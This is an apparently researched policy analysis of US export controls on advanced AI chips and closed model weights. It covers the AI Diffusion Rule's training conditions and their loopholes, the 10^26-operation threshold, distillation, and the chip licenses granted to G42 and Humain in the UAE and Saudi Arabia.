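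Companies headquartered in the trusted group could apply to become "universal" validated end users, a status that covered data centers in most of the world with one approval. They could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the trusted group and at most 7% in any one country outside it. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A US company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's entire country allocation.

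### What validated data centers had to do

Validated end users also had to accept the conditions BIS listed in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. The seventh condition barred them from training a controlled model, "in whole or in part", either at a site outside the trusted group or on infrastructure rented to a company headquartered outside it. BIS expressly allowed their data centers to rent out chips for inference, and wrote that this would change only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States.

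BIS also let validated end users fine-tune a controlled model (train it further, usually to adapt it to a particular task) with up to 25% of the operations used to train the original. This allowance grows with the size of the original training run. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, it would be 10^26, the amount BIS treated as frontier training for a model trained from scratch.

Most of the other conditions concerned the chips, the site and the people:

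- Twice a year, the company reported how many chips of each type it had at each facility, including losses, failures and resales. A universal validated end user gave BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.
- Applicants for national status explained how they could verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers. Once approved, they sent BIS a list of current customers every six months.
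- Each site met the security controls of FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor attested to this every year. The server areas had no windows, and the company had procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
- The company screened everyone with unescorted access and was to exclude people who had worked for a D:5 country's government, military or intelligence service.
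- It kept usage logs and retained its compliance records for five years, and BIS could inspect both the records and the facilities.

The rule gave companies until January 15, 2026, a year after its publication, to meet the site, cybersecurity and personnel standards. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide.

Unlike the supercomputer safeguards of 1996, these conditions did not put the exporter's staff on site or require anyone to approve programs before they ran. That made them workable for a commercial cloud, but the operator had to monitor itself and report its own breaches. They did not require the operator to count the operations in a customer's training run. BIS would have had good information about where the chips were and who was renting them, but much less about what customers did with them.

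### What counts as training, and who does it

The main phrase of the promise under License Exception AIA is worded inconsistently. In the preamble, where BIS explained the rule, the owner agrees not to rent out computing "sufficient to train" a controlled model, which concerns how much computing the customer gets. The certification that the owner signs instead uses the phrase "for training", which concerns what the customer does with the computing.

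Suppose a Brazilian company rents 10,000 H100s for a year to run a chatbot. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform about 1.25 × 10^26 operations, which is enough to train a controlled model, so the preamble's wording forbids the rental. The certification permits it because nobody is training anything. Now suppose the company rents 2,500 chips for three months to complete a small part of a very large training run. The preamble's wording permits this rental because it is too small to train a controlled model on its own, but the certification forbids it because the chips are being used to help train one.

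The owner signs the certification, so its wording should normally prevail. The opening summary of Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) departs from that wording. It describes a commitment not to transfer chips outside the trusted countries, including by renting out access, but does not mention training. The more detailed account further down follows the certification. A cloud company that read only the summary might have turned away inference customers whom BIS meant to allow.

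A limit on capacity is easy to apply, since the owner can calculate the maximum operations from the contract, but it would also restrict many large customers who never train a model. The narrower limit on actual training fits BIS's purpose better, but an owner may not be able to tell training from inference. A permitted rental could also become prohibited months after signing, because a model becomes controlled only when its training passes 10^26 operations, and a customer could decide to extend a smaller run past that point. BIS noted that developers set a "compute budget" before they start, and a promise could have referred to that planned total.

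It can also be unclear who is doing the training. For example, a Polish landlord might provide the building and electricity for a data center in Warsaw, where a US cloud company with universal validated status owns and operates the chips and a French developer rents them to train a controlled model. The landlord neither owns nor operates the chips and has promised nothing about training. The cloud company may not "train" such a model in Poland, but the developer wrote the code and started the run. The separate ban on renting out infrastructure does not apply, because the developer is headquartered in France. Read literally, the conditions may not cover this run, even though BIS wanted to keep such training out of countries like Poland.

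BIS could have answered that the cloud company trained the model "in part" by running the machines. But a warning to cloud companies elsewhere in the same rule refers to services that "assist in training" a model. If BIS had used those words in the seventh condition, the cloud company would clearly have been responsible.

The AIA certification could create the opposite problem by making an owner responsible for another company's customers. The owner promised that the chips would not be used for prohibited rentals, whoever arranged them. If it leased its servers to a separate cloud company, it would be responsible for that company's contracts, even though the cloud company had not signed the certification. BIS handled this better for validated end users by requiring both the owner and any separate operator to get approval.

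The rule's definitions were also confusing. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, pointed out in comments to BIS that "ultimate consignee" meant the ultimate parent company in the low-volume exception but the party receiving the goods in the rest of the EAR. In License Exception AIA, it meant the owner of the chips. The association also asked BIS to define "headquartered", since nearly every limit in the rule depended on that word.

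Splitting a run into several contracts is a more practical way around the promise. A customer that needs 10,000 H100s for 293 days to reach 10^26 operations could rent that many from four owners in turn, for about 73 days each, and copy the partly trained model from one site to the next. No single contract would provide enough computing for a controlled model. The words "in whole or in part" cover each piece for validated end users, but the AIA certification lacks them, and neither text requires the owner to ask what the customer is doing elsewhere. BIS had included a similar requirement in its low-volume exception, which added up a buyer's purchases from every exporter.

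A clearer version of the AIA promise might read:

> If a customer or its ultimate parent is based outside the listed countries, the owner will not provide computing for any part of a training run planned to exceed 10^26 operations, and will not let any operator of the chips do so. Before such a customer and its affiliates use more than 7 million H100-equivalent chip-hours in 12 months, the owner will obtain a signed statement of the planned size of each of their training runs, including computing done at other sites. The customer may use the chips for inference without limit.

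Seven million chip-hours, or 1,000 H100s running for 293 days, is about 10^25 operations at 40% utilization, a tenth of the threshold. Billing records would show when a customer was approaching the limit. A run's planned size would determine, before it started, whether it was covered. Large inference customers would have some extra paperwork but could keep their chips. The clause would still fail if a customer lied about its plans or rented through companies with no visible connection to each other.

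### Objections from industry and on behalf of capped countries

The Semiconductor Industry Association submitted its comments on April 15, 2025, a month before the deadline, to give the new Trump administration time to change the rule. It complained that the Biden administration had written the rule without formally consulting industry, and that the rule covered ordinary computing products with no connection to national security. It warned mainly that customers facing caps would turn to other suppliers, and cited the expansion of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei into foreign cloud markets as evidence. This expansion showed that competitors existed, but not that they could supply enough advanced chips to replace Nvidia's.

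The association also criticized the choice of trusted countries. It said BIS had left out more than twenty NATO allies, including Poland and Czechia. The correct number was 19 of NATO's 32 members, but the complaint is fair. BIS said it had chosen countries with measures against diversion and with companies likely to use advanced AI in the common interest, but it did not explain why Spain met that test and Portugal did not. The association wanted BIS to use the lists of low-risk countries already in the EAR.

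The rule gave capped countries the same limit regardless of population. India and Luxembourg could each have imported about 50,000 H100s under ordinary licenses, or one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg. India could have imported many more by attracting national validated end users, since BIS allowed several in one country and gave each a separate ceiling. But this required an arrangement between the US and Indian governments, and either could withdraw from it. Capped countries would have needed continuing US approval for their largest data centers, which may have troubled their governments more than the size of the cap.

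The association also expected the caps to distort competition. A single large cloud company could use up a country's allocation, and companies would have a reason to keep rivals out by applying early and requesting more than they needed. BIS had partly anticipated this by requiring a purchase order with each application. The requirement would deter speculative applications, but a company with enough money could still place a large order first.

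Another objection was that chips still in production could count against the allocations of more than one country. Under a separate rule issued the same week, BIS presumed that many unfinished chips were advanced until shown otherwise. The association gave an example in which chips with a combined 0.9 million TPP passed through several countries during manufacture and used up 2.7 million TPP of those countries' allocations. The problem was smaller than the example suggests, because BIS had created an exception for manufacturing, and shipments under it did not count toward the caps. But the exception did not cover repair or refurbishment, and replacing a failed chip sometimes required a new license.

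The comments said little about the training promise. Near the end, the association observed that companies could use AI computing without having the hardware, and that chipmakers had no control over this. This is reasonable, since a chipmaker may have no contact with the customers of a data center it supplied. BIS would therefore have had to get any useful promise about training from the data centers' owners and operators.

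### The decision not to enforce the rule

On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation and damaged US diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. That instruction did not remove the regulation, so Akin Gump's title was premature. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) said that BIS had only begun the rescission, with a formal notice to follow and no timetable for a replacement.

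In the meantime, exporters had to work with rules that were still in the EAR but BIS had said it would not apply. BIS still wanted to restrict what people trained on exported chips. On the day it announced the decision, it issued a policy statement on advanced chips used to train AI models, along with guidance for companies on preventing diversion. But no chip owner ever had to give the AIA certification, so BIS never learned whether owners could keep a promise about what their customers trained.

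## The 2025 control on closed model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule limited what people could do with chips through training promises, and it also restricted the export of some finished models. BIS gives each kind of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and it created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights. BIS never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026. To write the control, BIS had to define a frontier model precisely, and many of the control's difficulties came from that definition.

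### Counting the operations

BIS counted the arithmetic in the original training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not the work of collecting and preparing the data. Its example was a simple network with N weights. For each piece of training data, the forward pass through the network takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes another 4N. For D pieces of data:

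operations = 6 × N × D

In a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models when BIS wrote the rule, had 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold.

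An inspector could not have classified a model from its weights alone, because they could have determined the number of parameters (N) but not the number of training tokens (D). The exporter would have needed records of the training run, so the control on weights depended on the same evidence as a limit on training.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. It expected the next generation of models to make weapons development and cyberattacks considerably easier. BIS called the number of operations "a reasonable proxy" for performance, and cited a consensus among researchers that more computing improves performance when the model's architecture stays the same.

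Architectures and training methods change, however. In the same rule, BIS wrote that developers of closed models had made proprietary advances that gave them more capability from the same amount of computing. A developer with such methods could have trained an unusually good model just below 10^26 operations and exported it without a license, while a less skilled competitor would have needed one to export a worse model trained above that threshold.

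A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. Suppose the largest training run took 10^26 operations in January 2025 and the scale quadrupled each year, roughly the pace BIS expected. By January 2027 the largest run would take 1.6 × 10^27 operations, sixteen times the threshold. If better methods also halved the computing needed for a given performance each year, a developer in 2027 could match the 2025 model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations and need no license. These rates are illustrative, but under them the control would cover more and more models behind the frontier and miss models as capable as those it was meant to stop.

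### Where the weights could go

A company needed a license to export controlled weights to any country or to transfer them within a foreign country. License Exception AIA, which also covered chips, removed this requirement for recipients headquartered in the trusted group. These recipients could receive weights almost anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau, provided they met the rule's security standards. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for recipients headquartered outside the group.

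BIS justified this strict policy by the harm a single mistake could cause. A terrorist organization that obtained the weights could gain permanent access to all of the model's capabilities. It could also more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a chatbot from helping with, for example, biological weapons.

A US developer could therefore have kept its model on its own secure servers in Brazil but would have needed a license to give a Brazilian bank a copy. The bank could still have used the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers without getting the weights. BIS placed no new restrictions on APIs, which was consistent with its older view of software. As the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes, BIS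 had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export if they could not download it.

The EAR can also treat the release of technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens inside the United States. BIS waived the new license requirement for permanent employees of companies headquartered in the trusted group, so a US developer's Chinese engineers could have worked with its weights without a license. Requiring licenses for them might have disrupted research, but the waiver left developers to guard against theft by insiders. Because the control applied to exports, it did not require developers to secure weights stored in the United States.

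### Models trained abroad

Weights produced in another country would ordinarily be outside US export rules. BIS covered many of them with a foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to certain items made abroad using US technology or equipment. The argument had three steps:

1. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with US technology is already subject to the EAR.
2. A data center that trains models on such chips counts as a plant, with the chips as a "major component" and the weights as its product.
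3. If a plant outside the United States produces closed weights with at least 10^26 training operations, those weights are subject to the EAR wherever they go.

The rule still covered a model's weights if someone later fine-tuned them on uncontrolled chips or compressed them by storing each number with fewer digits. It would not have covered a model trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction. BIS probably considered this a small gap, since it believed nobody could complete such a large training run without advanced chips and had found many foreign developers using chips made with US technology.

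Developers did not always need a license to transfer a model that was subject to the EAR. A French developer could have used License Exception AIA to send its model to a German company. An Indian developer that trained a controlled model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips could have run the model there and sold access through an API. But it would have needed a BIS license to give a copy to a bank in the same city, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. For countries outside the trusted group, this may have been a greater intrusion than the chip caps, because it gave the United States control over something their own companies had made.

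A foreign company could have its US subsidiary rent chips from a cloud provider in the United States, train a model on them and send the weights to headquarters. To address this, BIS added red flag 28 to its "Know Your Customer" guidance. The red flag applied when a provider helped train a controlled model for a customer whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, was outside the trusted group. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

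Hogan Lovells's summary reverses the roles, describing the foreign company's subsidiary as the cloud provider rather than the customer. BIS was concerned about customers, but the guidance did not forbid them to train models. A Brazilian company's subsidiary could train a controlled model in Texas and keep it there without a license. If the customer falsely said it would not export the weights, the cloud provider might have had no way to find out.

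### Exclusions for open models

The control did not cover published weights. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Small research groups could study the models' safety, and small companies could adapt them for purposes such as translation.

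This gave developers an incentive to publish their weights. A developer needed a license to send its weights to a single hospital in Poland, but not to publish them worldwide, including in China. Few companies would give away an expensive model just to avoid an export license. But the control would not have stopped a developer that already planned to publish, perhaps to attract users, however capable its model was.

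BIS also exempted modified versions of open models if the additional training stayed within a limit. BIS's explanation of the rule gave this limit as 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The regulation itself used 2.5 × 10^25 for the first figure and should prevail. If the 25% referred to the original model's training, it would have set the limit only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS knew of no open models that large.

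The fixed allowance would rarely have mattered either. A modified model was controlled only if its training reached 10^26 operations in total. To reach that total with 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations, the developer would have had to start with an open model trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

The last exclusion was meant to exempt closed models that were less capable than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a worse model than the one they could download. But the regulation compared training operations rather than capability. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than someone using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".

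The effective threshold was therefore the higher of 10^26 and this estimate. It could only rise, because BIS specified that improvements in algorithms should not reduce the estimate. The following sequence, with invented numbers, shows how the threshold would have moved:

| Event | Operations needed to match the best open model | Effective threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule takes effect | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
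| A developer publishes a much better model | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Researchers publish a method that halves the computing needed | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| A developer publishes a still better model | 2 × 10^26 with the new method | 3 × 10^26 |

After the last event, a company could use the new method to train a closed model with 2.5 × 10^26 operations and export it without a license, even though it might well be better than any open model. Conversely, a company that trained a disappointing model with 4 × 10^26 operations would need a license even if people could download a better one for free. BIS accepted these errors so that exporters would not have to worry that a new research paper had brought an exempt model back under control.

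Exporters would still have needed to know the current estimate. They could have relied on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or asked BIS to classify a model. The regulation did not specify the benchmarks or how to combine them. A developer might therefore have had to wait for the government to evaluate a rival's open model before knowing whether it could export its own.

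It is less clear which open models have passed 10^26 operations since January 2025. Outsiders can estimate a model's total when its developer discloses the model's size and the amount of training data. For example, Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights but uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. By BIS's formula, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. A prominent open model can therefore be far below 10^26, though this does not rule out a larger one, particularly from 2026.

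An open model could also have raised the threshold without passing 10^26 operations itself. If a developer had used an efficient secret method to train an open model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and everyone else had needed 2 × 10^26 to match it, the threshold would have doubled.

### Controlling weights or controlling training

BIS wanted to control both advanced chips and model weights because controlling only one would have left countries another way to get a frontier model. A country could obtain someone else's weights if it lacked the chips to train its own model, or train one on thousands of advanced chips if it could not obtain the weights.

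The two kinds of control apply at different stages and fail in different ways:

| | Weights | Training activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What someone can observe | A file and, if the holder keeps honest records, who received copies | Many chips working together for weeks, though not necessarily what they are computing |
| When the control takes effect | After training, when someone wants to send a copy abroad | Before or during the run |
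| How easily it moves | In minutes or hours over a network | Chips move slowly, but a customer can continue a run in another data center |
| What one failure costs | Every recipient can keep the model and make more copies | Someone trains one forbidden model, and regulators may still prevent the next |

Model weights are much easier to move than chips. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive and takes about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Moving 10,000 chips requires shipping servers, finding a building and connecting a power supply. Weights also usually don't pass through customs, where an officer can count servers.

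Exports of weights are therefore hard to police, and a license requirement mainly affects companies that intend to comply. The requirement could have stopped a US developer from openly selling copies to a foreign bank, but it would have done little against a spy, who would not apply for a license. BIS's security standards for weights stored abroad addressed this threat more directly.

A limit on training gives regulators more time to act than a control on weights does. Under the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H200s would take 293 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so an inspector who discovered the run after a month could still stop most of it. But once a run ends, its weights are as easy to copy as any others, so missing one forbidden run may leave regulators with the problem that the weights control was meant to prevent.

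Controlling training also intrudes more on ordinary customers than controlling weights does. A weights control affects only those who want to transfer a very large closed model. To enforce a limit on training, a data center may have to examine the work of many customers who are far below the threshold, including those who only run inference.

### Copying a model through its answers

BIS did not restrict API access, so the control also did not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The developer never obtains the original weights and still needs chips to train its own model, but it can transfer some of the original model's abilities for much less than the original cost.

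BIS anticipated this in how it counted operations. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train it. For example, a model trained with 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26, would count as using at least 2.1 × 10^26 operations and could be controlled.

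Splitting the work among several closed models would not necessarily have avoided the rule. If their answers together accounted for more than 10% of the training, the developer had to count the training of the largest one. BIS also tried to avoid double counting when the models had a common ancestor.

The 10% allowance was generous. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, so its developer could have used up to 1.7 trillion tokens of another model's answers without having to count the operations used to train that model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models distilled from its R1 model using 800,000 examples. Even at 10,000 tokens each, those examples would total 8 billion tokens, about half a percent of the 1.7 trillion allowed.

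The counting rule had other gaps. A developer might not know how many operations a competitor's closed model had taken, and could escape the control by publishing its own distilled model. If the distilled model became the best open one, it could raise the threshold for everyone else and even loosen the control on the original model.

Distillation later became a subject of dispute between governments. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself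 illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models to build competing ones.

How much Chinese developers gained from distillation is uncertain. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a control on weights would not have covered the most important route by which American capabilities reached China. Model providers can limit further distillation by looking for suspicious patterns of requests and closing accounts, though they cannot recover the answers they have already given. Once someone has the weights, providers can no longer limit copying.

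### Removal without a replacement

The weights control remained in the EAR for 18 months after the May 2025 announcement that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement had suspended the license requirement for weights in practice, although the requirement was still legally in effect. GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress as a rule. Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only explained how it would use its discretion.

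BIS drafted a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", and sent it to the White House as a final rule on February 26, 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported. The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for exporting AI technology securely. The agenda did not mention model weights, so it is unclear whether the draft would have controlled them. BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

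BIS removed ECCN 4E091 on November 19, 2026, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule lists no new control on weights. The closest thing to a successor in 2026 was the much narrower January policy on H200 sales to China, under which BIS asked exporters to verify limits on who could receive weights trained on the exported chips.

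## Licenses for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters still needed licenses to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The rule would have set published ceilings and conditions for both countries. Instead, US officials negotiated with the two governments and with two state-backed companies that build data centers and rent out computing power, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Riyadh. The officials announced how many chips they had approved but published few of the terms, and none of the public terms limits what the companies may train.

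### How the deals came together

The UAE's deal grew out of a $1.5 billion business partnership that Microsoft and G42 announced in April 2024. The partnership included an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, this agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and both governments advised on it closely. The embassy does not say who can enforce it.

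The US and UAE governments added their own framework in May 2025, with joint commitments to protect technology, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The UAE also agreed to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. These investments delayed an early set of chip licenses for months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained about the delay, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*.

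Less is public about the Saudi negotiations. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that the company had given US officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei (Bloomberg Government, *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025).

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales to both companies. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and added that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them. That wording suggests that some details were still unsettled when Commerce announced the approvals.

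### Shipments and the July 2026 rule

The UAE's ambassador to the United States, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on May 8, 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). He did not say how many.

In Saudi Arabia, systems using AMD chips were serving Humain's customers by late August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain and Nvidia announced plans in October for about 27,000 more processors, with the first phase due by the end of the year. If these are no more powerful than GB300s, they could fit within the original approval. Fifty of the planned 84 megawatts are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands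 Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for AI chips going to G42, its subsidiary Core42 and UAE government agencies, including the armed forces. It also approved eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, for their operations in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the change, which moved the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5, a group of favored countries. Exporters still need a license to send AI chips to any other company in the UAE. The Saudi company Humain got no comparable exemption.

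The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The two companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The rule doesn't define a US company, so it is unclear whether moving their headquarters would be enough or their ownership would also have to change.

The July rule sets no maximum quantity for G42. It may also have released the company from the terms of its earlier license, since conditions lapse once an item no longer needs a license. BIS did not state in the rule that the November 2025 requirements would continue, and G42's entry on the list of approved companies contains no security, reporting or training condition. G42 may still have such duties under an agreement with one or both governments, but it's not clear that breaking such an agreement would violate the EAR.

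### Public and confidential terms

The terms that officials and the companies have made public cover mainly who gets the chips and how they are protected:

| Subject | What is public | What is confidential or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for each company in November 2025; no cap for G42 in the July 2026 rule | Whether a government agreement still limits G42's purchases |
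| Security and reporting | Both are required, and BIS monitors compliance | The standards, the contents of the reports and the penalties |
| Barred customers | The users and uses restricted by Part 744 of the EAR | Any further exclusions, and how the companies must screen customers |
| Chinese access | Humain's promise about Huawei; G42's plan to show who uses its chips | Any specific limits on Chinese customers, staff or investors |
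| Training by local developers | No limit | Whether a confidential limit exists |

Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that people familiar with the approvals declined to describe the security conditions to Bloomberg. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of guards, locks and network defenses would help a thief. But the government could disclose whether a license caps the size of training runs without weakening security, as it did in the AI Diffusion Rule.

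Part 744 still applies to recipients that no longer need a license, and it bars many weapons uses and dealings with listed organizations. BIS made one exception in July, when it lifted some restrictions on missile and drone work in the UAE. Part 744 has never capped the size of an ordinary commercial training run.

### G42's compliance system

G42 keeps its US chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it describes as a secure computing framework developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. The company screens staff, restricts who can enter the buildings or log in to the machines, monitors and logs activity, and separates the regulated systems from others. It says its controls are "aligned with" principles in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls.

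These measures resemble the AI Diffusion Rule's conditions for validated data centers, but that rule also required an accredited outside assessor to attest to a site's security every year. G42 names no outside auditor. In a press release carried by Medianet (2025), it described the system as approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. Al Otaiba said it had "active oversight by both governments", according to ANI's *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation* (2026). BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE. None of this shows how often US officials inspect the machines or what they may examine.

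The State Department said in April 2026 that the environment was already operating, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department also said that G42 and its US partners were exploring an addition called the Common Operating Picture. G42 intends the addition to show continuously where its chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The UAE Embassy describes it as a pilot that uses cryptography to track "every 'token' and workload."

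If those are language-model tokens, the system could help check a limit on training, because BIS's formula for operations depends on the number of training tokens. An inspector would also need to know the model's size and be able to tell training from inference. But the system's stated purpose is to show that nobody is using the chips to violate export rules, which today mostly means checking customers' identities. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, called the system "a voluntary framework". Unless a license or another binding agreement requires the system, G42 could presumably stop using it without breaking US law.

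### How much training the chips allow

The November approvals were small compared with the companies' plans but large enough for serious training. The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 of these chips uses about 140 kilowatts, as reported in The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 68 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) equates 200 megawatts of similar chips with 253,000 H100s, so each company's 35,000 chips would be equivalent to about 87,000 H100s. That is more than the 50,000 the AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to a whole country through 2027, but less than the 100,000 it would have let a validated data center company install in one country by the end of 2025.

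G42 is building Stargate UAE, a cluster in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI. Epoch expects the first 200 megawatts to start operating in December 2026 and the full gigawatt in January 2028. The table estimates training times for these fleets at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. The last column uses the earlier illustration of frontier growth, in which the largest training run reaches about 1.3 × 10^27 operations by November 2026.

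| Fleet | Approximate H100s | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 1.3 × 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company's November 2025 approval | 87,000 | 34 days | 14 months |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 253,000 | 12 days | 5 months |
| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt | 2.02 million | 35 hours | 19 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers would halve these times. The times for the November approval would halve again if Commerce was counting GB300 modules, which each contain two processors, rather than single processors.

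G42 or Humain could thus have passed the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold in about a month by using all of its approved chips together. Matching the largest runs of late 2026 would have taken much longer, so the cap on approved chips restricted frontier training for a while. The cap has not limited G42 since July, and until at least April 2027 G42 can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. Humain's cap could also rise quickly. On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

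### Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

Local developers are the clearest test of whether the terms restrict training or only access, because they may be fully entitled to use the chips. The UAE's best-known model families are Falcon, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and K2, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, an Arabic model that is one of Humain's own products, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

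These developers have worked far below the frontier. Falcon 180B, which the institute released in 2023, has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Its training took 3.8 × 10^24 operations by BIS's formula, about 4% of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold. The chips approved for G42 could repeat the run in about 30 hours.

Humain is the simplest case because it both holds the chips and develops the ALLaM model. Neither a rule against Chinese customers nor a rule about who may enter the data center would restrict it from training a much larger version of ALLaM. The uses described in the license application could limit training, but the application is confidential. If it described the purpose as general AI computing, training a frontier model would probably be allowed.

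The Emirati developers may have to rent chips rather than import them. BIS's July approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and organizations that depend on government grants, so the university in particular may not be able to import chips without a license. It could presumably rent them from G42. The rule requires that "all end users" of exported chips be approved, but this may not cover renters, because they never receive the chips and BIS has traditionally not treated remote use as an export. In that case, no public term would stop the university from training a model with 10^26 operations or more.

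Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a validated data center in the UAE could not have hosted that run if the developer meant to keep the weights private. But the training condition did not cover open models, and both Falcon and K2 have been released openly. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in July 2026 that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). If anyone trained such a model on G42's chips and published the weights, developers in China could download them, even if G42 had kept every Chinese customer off its machines.

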